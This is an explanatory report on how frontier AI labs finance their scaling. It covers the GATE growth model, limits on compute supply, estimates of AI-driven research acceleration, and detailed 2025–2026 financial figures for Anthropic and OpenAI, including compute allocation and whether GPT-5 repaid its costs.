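GATE models a single planner who controls all the world's output, with no separate labs, customers or lenders. The planner divides output between consumption now and investment for later to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The gap in the reinvestment model does not arise, because the planner needs no outside funding. Investment is limited only by how much consumption people should give up this year and how quickly factories can expand.

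In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the best investment in AI for 2025 in their model was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They reason that the world pays workers around $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner is worth an enormous upfront cost. Actual AI investment was still just under 1% of world output in 2026. Under the model's default settings, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely.

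Epoch built optional settings to make the planner behave more like real investors. One accounts for companies capturing only part of the value of their research. When Potlogea and Ho set the perceived effect of research spending to a tenth of its true effect, first-year investment barely changed. Another setting adds uncertainty about how far automation can go. With both settings on and even odds that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output.

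GATE's uncertainty setting is its closest equivalent to investors watching sales. The planner considers several possible paths for automation, which are identical at first, though some level off before AI can do everything. Each time a larger model automates more work than one of these paths allows, the planner rules that path out and adjusts the investment plan. Product revenue gives real investors similar information, but GATE's planner commits 15% of world output before seeing any such evidence.

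Potlogea and Ho listed possible reasons why real investors spend so much less, including fear of regulation, the cost of automating physical work and a dislike of uncertain bets, but said they could not identify the main one. They took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that the planner's choice isn't meant to represent what a market would do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls the $25 trillion figure dubious, because the returns to scaling are so uncertain and the costs so large that overestimating the returns would be ruinous.

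The last explanation seems the most useful for understanding how revenue affects investment. If nobody knows whether a model a thousand times larger will pay off, it makes sense to build one a few times larger, see what customers pay for it, and then decide on the next. GATE shows how much investment the eventual returns might justify if this caution were unnecessary. It provides little information about how much investment each dollar of sales leads to, and Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* lists calibrating GATE with real-world data as work still to be done.

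### The ceiling on computing power

In the reinvestment model, a lab with enough money can always buy more computing power. That has been roughly true because the leading labs use only part of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute.

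OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Total AI compute has grown more slowly, roughly tripling in 2025 because the big cloud companies increased their capital spending by 70% and chips improved. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of its compute.

The two labs can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. Suppose they start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the total triples. Their share would rise to 27% after one year and 84% after five. Around then, they could grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch calculated that to keep up fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI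 has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Davidson's framework has much the same ceiling. In it, the largest training run grows quickly while its share of the world's chips is rising, then more slowly once that share can rise no further.

Reinvested revenue buys less computing power when chip supply is near its limit. If two labs both double their budgets and chip factories can supply only 50% more, much of the extra money goes into higher prices. There were signs of this in 2026, when the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% and Epoch considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. The condition about chip prices in Cunningham and colleagues' model then starts to matter, because a lab might pass the three-dollar test in the table above and still be unable to triple its computing power.

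Epoch does not expect AI progress to stop when capital spending reaches its ceiling. Even if spending stayed flat, the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing for years, and labs could keep training better models with the same amount of compute. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the size of the current world economy in about six years, according to calculations by You and Bye. Either revenue growth will slow before then or the economy will change radically.

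### When AI does the research

These limits would matter less if AI could improve AI without more chips. A lab whose models found better algorithms by themselves would get more capability from the computing power it already had, and would need less new money from customers or investors.

GATE leaves out the possibility that AI could improve itself rapidly with little growth in either chips or the wider economy. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged in 2025 that some AI researchers considered their model far too conservative because those researchers expected this to happen. In GATE, software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year.

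Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to a *self-sustaining acceleration*, which they defined as AI progress speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests.

Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about a doubling of effort. For AI alone to sustain the acceleration, a 4.5-point gain would have to roughly double the productivity of AI research, or raise it by about 15% per point. The researchers roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 4.5-point gain raises productivity by only about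 half, and the acceleration dies out.

The 9% figure rests largely on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be wrong by enough to matter. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about 4 times from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. They conclude that the effect has been strengthening and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

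Several things could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. Researchers have to test new ideas, and even good ideas take computing power to test. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labor can substitute for computing power, but the results were inconclusive. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues, who argued the same year that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements only help at large scale, labs still need to pay for large-scale computing. AI may also speed up only the work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and the remaining work would then limit overall progress.

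Automating research also requires spending on compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. By October, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. AI researchers cost less than human ones for many tasks, but running them in large numbers requires many chips.

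For now, automated research probably works together with revenue more than it replaces it. The 9% estimate excludes money, but Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model adds the strengths of the research loop and the money loop. At 9% per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6, where 1 is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, so the money loop has to supply the other 0.4. Counting only the extra training compute that revenue buys, this would require each point on the index to raise revenue by about 6%. That is a modest figure for an industry whose sales have been more than tripling every year, although it assumes labs can turn money into chips without hitting the ceiling.

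Cunningham and colleagues note that labs' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations, so the relevant figure may be the total money a better model attracts from any source. Nobody has published a credible estimate of that figure.

If the research loop became strong enough by itself, a lab might have reason to sell less, because the chips that answer customers' requests could run AI researchers instead. Davidson thought some labs might choose to improve their best models rather than deploy them. He still expected them to put some effort into easy sales, since the income would help them raise more investment.

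## What the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show

Until 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess what Anthropic and OpenAI earned and spent, because both were private companies that published no accounts. In June, the journalist Ed Zitron published detailed figures for OpenAI in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, after seeing its audited statements for 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before they sell shares to the public, followed on October 26. An amendment a week later added Anthropic's results for July to September.

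OpenAI's figures come from a leak to a harsh critic of the industry, though the Financial Times checked them. Anthropic published its own figures, but its 2026 results are unaudited.

### Anthropic's move towards break-even

Anthropic's revenue covered a little over a third of its costs in 2025 and all of them in the second quarter of 2026. The table is in billions of dollars. The second- and third-quarter results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the first-quarter results are Rijo's half-year totals minus the second quarter.

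| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating profit or loss | Cost coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | about 12.6 | about −8 | about 36% |
| 2026, first quarter | 4.7 | 6.4 | −1.7 | 74% |
| 2026, second quarter | 11.6 | 10.6 | +1.0 | 109% |
| 2026, third quarter | 17.0 | 17.5 | −0.6 | 97% |
| **2026, nine months** | **33.2** | **34.5** | **−1.3** | **96%** |

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion over nine months. Anthropic's costs were therefore about $34.5 billion, and revenue covered 96% of them. Those costs include research, so customers were paying for nearly everything Anthropic did, including the development of its next models.

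Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the last seven, and lost $567 million in the third.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for that loss. It bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and it took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If it had taken the charge but paid about 11% less for the short-term computing, it would have broken even.

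The slowdown in revenue growth seems more important than the loss. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144% and costs rose 65%, which produced the profit. In the third, revenue rose only 47%, while costs rose 66%, or 47% without the donation charge. Even without that charge, revenue was no longer covering a growing share of costs. Part of the reason was that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

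Cost coverage can also make a lab's finances look stronger than they are if the lab builds ahead of demand. A company spreads the cost of servers it will use for five years over that period, so it may spend much more cash today than its operating costs suggest. Anthropic has relied heavily on other companies' data centers but is now moving to dedicated infrastructure. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted by MarketWatch, thinks the company has used its capital efficiently so far and expects this move to test that efficiency.

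### OpenAI's larger gap

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion. It spent $7.5 billion on the direct cost of that revenue, $19.18 billion on research and development, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion on administration. These costs total $34.0 billion, so revenue covered 38% of them.

OpenAI's gross profit was $5.6 billion. If all of it went to research and development first, customers paid for 29% of that spending. If it went first to sales, marketing and administration, which cost $1.7 billion more than the gross profit, customers paid for none of the research and development.

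OpenAI was also far from a self-financing loop. It spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and about 2.5 times as much in 2025. In 2025 it made $0.71 of gross profit for every dollar it had spent on research in 2024, but it would have needed about $2.46 to pay for the 2025 research out of sales.

Gross profit grew faster than research spending, rising more than fivefold from $1.05 billion in 2024. But because it started so low, the research spending not covered by gross profit still doubled, from $6.8 billion to $13.6 billion.

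OpenAI's results for 2026 are only partly public. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts revenue at $6.7 billion in the second quarter, up 18% from the first, and $10 billion in the third. Its loss figures are adjusted, which here means that they exclude stock pay (shares given to employees as part of their wages). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) later put the third-quarter loss at about $13.5 billion, including stock pay. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

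| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating loss | Cost coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 30% |
| 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | 20.9 | 38% |
| 2026, second quarter, without stock pay | 6.7 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 40% |
| 2026, third quarter, without stock pay | 10.0 | 20.9 | 10.9 | 48% |
| 2026, third quarter, with stock pay | 10.0 | 23.5 | 13.5 | 43% |

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it had been a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion, while costs excluding stock-based pay rose by $4.1 billion. Revenue covered a slowly rising share of those costs, but the gap in dollars grew, so investors had to supply more money.

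The cash figures support the same conclusion. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending accelerated in the second half of 2026 and that its cash use for the year will be about 80% above an earlier forecast. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. If customers' payments roughly match that revenue, a $45 billion cash burn means the company is spending about $80 billion, with customers supplying about 44% of it.

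OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion and cash use of $40 billion in 2027, which would raise the customers' share to about 72%. Revenue would have to triple, but annualized revenue barely moved in the two months to the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

OpenAI could not have spent on this scale without outside capital. It had about $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, and now expects to use $45 billion in 2026. It would have run out of cash during the year without the $122 billion funding round it closed in March.

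### Accounting choices that change the answer

Comparing the two companies' revenue is not quite fair to OpenAI, because they count some sales differently. Both sell some of their AI through cloud companies, which keep part of what the customer pays. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100. Anthropic uses *gross* booking, recording the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI uses *net* booking for certain partner sales, recording only its own share as revenue. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on matters such as which company controls the customer relationship.

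Suppose the cloud company keeps $20 and the lab has $100 of other costs. Under gross booking, the lab has revenue of $100 and costs of $120, so its cost coverage is 83%. Under net booking, it has revenue of $80 and costs of $100, so coverage is 80%. The lab loses $20 either way. Gross booking adds the same amount to revenue and costs, which raises coverage for a lab that is losing money and makes the business look bigger.

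The choice explains why news reports in autumn 2026 gave OpenAI's annualized revenue as both $70 billion and $50 billion. OpenAI calculated the higher figure using Anthropic's method because investors wanted a direct comparison. If the same ratio applies to its third-quarter results, gross booking would raise revenue from $10 billion to $14 billion and costs from $23.5 billion to $27.5 billion. Revenue would then cover 51% of costs instead of 43%, and Anthropic's lead in quarterly revenue would shrink from $7 billion to $3 billion.

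Switching to net booking would hardly change Anthropic's coverage, because its revenue and costs are close. For example, if cloud companies kept $3 billion of its nine-month revenue, coverage would still be 96%.

Whether to count stock pay as an expense depends on the question. Stock pay uses no cash, so a lab can spend on computing power what it would otherwise have spent on salaries. That is a good reason to exclude it when estimating whether a lab will run short of cash. But customers haven't paid for work that employees did in exchange for shares. Existing shareholders bear that cost because they end up owning a smaller percentage of the company, and employees are in effect investing some of their wages. The figures that include stock pay therefore seem better for measuring how much scaling customers pay for.

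Anthropic's adjusted figures exclude stock pay and the donation charge. On this basis, according to Nolan, its profit fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third because of the expensive short-term computing. Adjusted costs in the third quarter were therefore 85% of revenue, which gives coverage of 118%.

| Method, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All operating costs | 97% | 43% |
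| Adjusted costs | 118% | 48% |
| All operating costs, with gross booking at both companies | 97% | about 51% |

No choice of method closes the gap between the two companies. The choice does decide whether Anthropic made a profit in the quarter.

Net losses are much less useful here. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, more than eighty times its operating loss. Most of it came from *convertible notes*, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a lab worth $100 billion, in return for the right to 1% of the company. If the lab's value rises to $300 billion, that 1% is worth $3 billion, and the lab has to record a $2 billion charge although it has paid out no money. Anthropic's net loss was so large because investors had come to value the company so highly.

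OpenAI had a similar charge of $41.55 billion in 2025, the year it changed its corporate form. The charge brought its net loss to about $60 billion. OpenAI assigned $38.5 billion of that loss to the company itself and the rest to other ownership interests. Zitron wrote that it was unclear what this split meant. Treating the full net losses as costs would put coverage at 18% for OpenAI in 2025 and 24% for Anthropic in 2026, which would badly understate the share of costs that customers paid.

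Some of OpenAI's customers are also its investors. SoftBank paid it $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together about 9% of revenue. These payments may have been ordinary purchases, but if they depended on the investments, they were closer to outside capital. Excluding them lowers coverage from 38% to 35%.

OpenAI paid Microsoft far more, $17.2 billion, which was half of OpenAI's total costs. Microsoft may therefore have funded OpenAI both for a share in its future profits and for the business that OpenAI brings to Microsoft's cloud.

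### The $131 billion Anthropic had not spent

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the middle of 2026 and still had about $131 billion. He concluded that the company had spent very little money. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June. These figures alone do not show that Anthropic could have done without its investors.

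The $131 billion cannot have paid for any earlier model, because Anthropic still had it. The relevant figure for who paid for those models is the missing $10 billion, which roughly matches the company's losses: more than $8 billion in 2025, another $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and some amount in earlier years. The match is only approximate because operating losses include non-cash costs.

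Anthropic therefore probably spent most of the $10 billion in 2025, when revenue from customers covered about 36% of its costs. If it had been limited to its own revenue that year, it could have spent about $4.6 billion instead of about $12.6 billion. It would have had to cut research, staff or the computing power that served its customers. The models and coding tools that earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 depended on work from 2025 and earlier. Anthropic would surely have earned much less with the smaller budget, though nobody can say how much less.

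Investors also put in enough early money to cover nearly all of those losses. Anthropic had raised about $1.5 billion by May 2023. Amazon invested another $8.0 billion in convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's filings. These investments alone total about $9.5 billion.

Anthropic's finances were very different by the time it raised its later money. When a round in May 2026 valued the company at about $965 billion, its sales were approaching its costs. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so it didn't need new investment to pay its bills for those six months.

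Mowshowitz's observation shows how little outside capital a lab can use if its products sell very quickly. Anthropic used about $10 billion before customers paid nearly all its running costs. Dina reports that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding.

Anthropic has also agreed to spend roughly $895 billion, mostly on computing power. It owes $447.5 billion of that before the end of 2030, which is more than three times the cash it held in June. Williams argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on computing power. Its reserves make its spending commitments more credible and would give it more time if sales fell short of expectations.

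Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, but this includes a credit line, so the increase since June doesn't mean it had earned or raised another $15 billion.

### Which products bring in the money

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the *token*, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue.

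That is an average of about $2.2 million per large customer. The remaining 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230 a year, or $19 a month. A programmer with a $20 monthly subscription is close to that average. Together, the smaller customers brought in about a third as much as the 11,900 large ones, so businesses contribute most of what Anthropic can spend on research.

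Most of Anthropic's revenue growth seems to have come from existing customers using its products more. Its *net revenue retention* was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, though the two measures may not cover exactly the same customers.

Coding tools are an important part of this, though it is hard to say how large. Claude Code, which can carry out programming tasks by itself, went on general sale in mid-2025. By February 2026 it was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was then $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for about 18%.

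Writing code probably brought in a larger share of revenue than Claude Code's share alone. Software companies that build their own coding tools on Claude pay by the token, and those payments don't count as Claude Code revenue. Spending by other office workers also hints at this. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't use Claude for coding average less than $75 a month. Anthropic would need about 29 million of them to earn the $26.1 billion that its large customers paid.

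Revenue from usage-based pricing can grow very quickly, but it can also shrink quickly, because customers can cut their spending without canceling anything. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that the revenue looked repeatable but was not necessarily guaranteed by contract. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share was down to 21% in the third quarter, which makes the company a little less exposed to any one of them.

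OpenAI started with consumers. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and for years its subscriptions were the company's best-known source of income. But by November, most of OpenAI's revenue came from businesses, according to its president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that he also said the business side had doubled in the third quarter. If he meant quarterly revenue, business sales rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion and supplied about three-quarters of OpenAI's growth in that quarter.

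Advertising still brings in little of OpenAI's revenue. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called the idea a last resort. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that ads were bringing in $1 billion on an annualized basis by August. That was about 2% of the company's annualized revenue in September. Even if ads cost nothing to run, a year of ad revenue at that rate would pay for less than three weeks of OpenAI's research and development at its 2025 level.

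## How labs divide computing power between research and customers

Customers' payments can finance scaling only if a lab has money and chips left after serving those customers. Company accounts show the money fairly well but much less about the chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish how many they use for research and how many for customers.

Most AI chips can switch between serving customers and running research experiments, so in the short run a customer's request generally uses capacity that researchers could have had. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of the labs' models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a lab may be unable to move that capacity to research. Chips spread over many sites are also hard to combine for one large training run, though they can still run smaller experiments.

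### The split in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving compute, so research took nearly three-quarters of the total. The figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which included a forecast for the rest of the year. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving, and $1 billion as one year's share of other research computing, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years and so counted $2 billion. If it meant four years, research compute would be $7 billion, or 80% of the total. The serving figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products.

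By 2025, OpenAI split its compute spending roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Spending on research compute rose to $8.3 billion, and spending on serving compute rose to about $8.8 billion. Customers took a much larger share than before, but the computing power available for research still grew. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total computing power increased from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If each year's spending split also applies to the chips, research computing power roughly tripled, from the equivalent of about 285,000 H100s to about 870,000.

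Epoch AI also compared Anthropic's spending in 2025 with that of two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Epoch's figures.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
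| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| **Total costs** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
| Research share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| Revenue left after serving, as a share of research compute | 44% | 11% | 10% |

The two Chinese companies' figures come from the documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its own "optimistic" projections, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. Epoch inferred the serving cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means serving took the other 60% of revenue.

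Anthropic's total costs in 2025 were about $12.6 billion, according to its stock-market filing. Epoch's estimate was much lower, at $9.7 billion, partly because the loss figure it used excludes depreciation. Epoch's estimate of $6.8 billion for computing looks better. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra, which would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That is plausible, given that Anthropic spent roughly $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

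A lab can apparently devote a smaller share of its computing power to research than a competitor does and still do far more research. Z.ai used nearly all its computing power for research because it had few customers to serve, but it spent about $30 million a month on that research, while Anthropic spent about $340 million.

No comparable breakdown exists for Anthropic in 2026 because the filing combines computing costs for research and customers. The combined cost reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Josh You estimated that total compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

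The missing breakdown of computing costs between research and customers matters less than it would have a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue did not cover its computing bill in 2025, but in the third quarter of 2026 it covered the whole bill and left about $7 billion for staff and other costs.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the labs had been using about 50% of their computing power for research, 10% for developing the models they release, and 40% for serving customers (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, 2026). This is the best available guess about the current split, but he did not explain how he arrived at the numbers.

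### Why final training runs are a small part of the cost

Epoch estimated that final training runs accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went to work such as experiments, generating training data, and training models that OpenAI never released. Most of the $500 million was probably for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost $130 million at the low end of all three ranges and $1.2 billion at the high end, which is still less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

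Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai. They took each company's spending on research compute from its listing documents, then estimated the cost of training the models it released. For each training run, they divided the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplied by the chip's hourly rental price. They compared each period's spending with the training costs of models released a quarter later, because labs pay for research before they publish the result.

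| Company | Research compute in the period studied | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the $141 million still includes research on them. The percentages also measure spending, not computation. Experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs and waiting than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

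Three companies are too few to show whether labs behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. For a lab at the frontier, the estimates suggest that revenue has to cover about ten times the cost of the final training run. The estimates may also help explain how research and customers can share chips, since a lab can more easily postpone a small experiment for a few hours when many customers are online than interrupt a training run that lasts months.

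### Did GPT-5 repay its costs?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on December 11. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) asked in *Can AI companies become profitable?* whether GPT-5 had earned back its costs in those four months. Because OpenAI's finances are not available for individual models, they counted everything the company sold in that period, including older models. The table uses their March 2026 revision, which has a higher figure for the cost of serving customers and a lower one for marketing.

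| Line | $ billion | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | Monthly sales grew from $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December |
| Serving compute | −4.3 | A proportional share of the year's $8.8 billion, plus $0.2 billion for other equipment |
| **Gross profit** | **1.8** | |
| Staff who run the products | −1.2 | 40% of the pay and shares of about 3,500 employees |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 | Spending in 2024, scaled up with revenue |
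| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 | 1.6 to 2 times the 2024 level |
| **Result before research** | **−0.1** | |
| Microsoft's share of revenue | −1.2 | About 20%, a rate neither company has confirmed |
| **Result after Microsoft's share** | **−1.3** | |

OpenAI therefore kept about 30% of its revenue as gross profit, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. After other running costs, it roughly broke even before paying for research. The staff cost is one of the weakest estimates. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% of employees' time went to running products, to match the share of compute that went to customers, but they revised that compute share to about half. Using half for staff too would add $0.3 billion to the cost.

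Free users accounted for 40–50% of serving compute but brought in no subscription income. Serving them cost about $4 billion over the whole of 2025, nearly half the cost of OpenAI's research compute.

To estimate what GPT-5 cost to develop, Sevilla and colleagues started from a figure of $15 billion for OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025: $8.3 billion for research compute, $4.6 billion for staff, and the rest for data, offices and other equipment. They counted only the spending between April 16, when OpenAI released its o3 model, and GPT-5's launch. That came to $5.3 billion, and GPT-5's gross profit covered about a third of it.

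Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of dates is arbitrary. The $5.3 billion figure leaves out work on earlier reasoning models that also helped GPT-5, and it includes some spending that will help later models. OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked after the study, show more research spending and a higher gross margin than Sevilla and colleagues assumed, but they do not change the result much. With those figures, GPT-5 would have repaid about 39% of its cost.

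GPT-5's main problem was its short life. OpenAI's gross profit rose to between $0.6 billion and $0.7 billion a month after GPT-5.2 came out. If GPT-5 could have earned that much itself, it would have repaid the $5.3 billion after five or six more months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same generation doesn't close the gap, because GPT-5.2 needed its own research. By early March 2026, the combined gross profit was about $4 billion, against development costs of more than $7 billion.

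### Can each model be profitable while the company loses money?

Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI was profitable on inference, and added, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the related argument that each model can pay for itself even while the company loses money on the next one.

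In a hypothetical example, a lab spends $1 billion developing a model, which earns $2 billion of gross profit the following year. That year the lab spends $5 billion on a second model, so it loses $3 billion. The second model earns $10 billion while the lab spends $25 billion on a third, and the loss grows to $15 billion. Each model earns twice its development cost, and the lab loses money only because each model costs five times as much as the last. If the third model earns $50 billion and the lab spends $25 billion on its replacement instead of $125 billion, the lab makes $25 billion.

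GPT-5's figures don't fit this pattern. A lab that recovers only a third of what it spends on each model will lose money even if it stops increasing its spending. Altman's narrower claim, which excludes training, is also doubtful for that period. OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs, or made about $0.9 billion excluding the cost of the $1 billion of shares it gave to staff who ran the products.

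SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that training has become part of the cost of goods sold and should be counted as such. GPT-5's four-month life supports this, because a lab that stopped training would soon have little to sell. At least some research spending is therefore more like replacing worn-out machines than building a new factory.

Anthropic's results in 2026 are much closer to what Amodei described. In the first nine months, its revenue exceeded its entire computing bill by $14.4 billion, more than its total spending in 2025. Unless serving customers has large costs besides computing, the 2025 research has paid for itself. GPT-5 shows that a leading model can fail to repay its costs, but its results seem to be a poor guide to what the most successful models earn now.

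### The shortage of spring 2026

In spring 2026, demand for Anthropic's products exceeded its computing capacity. The company limited how much paying users could use them at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Anthropic also had outages.

Part of the cause was caution about buying too much computing capacity. A lab has to order capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. Buying too little loses some customers, but buying too much could bankrupt the company, and Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. Kim writes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Amodei had criticized rivals for taking excessive risks and had said in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them. Kim thought Altman's heavier spending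 increasingly looked right.

Demand then grew very fast. In May, Amodei said Anthropic could grow 80-fold during the year, according to Parekh in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

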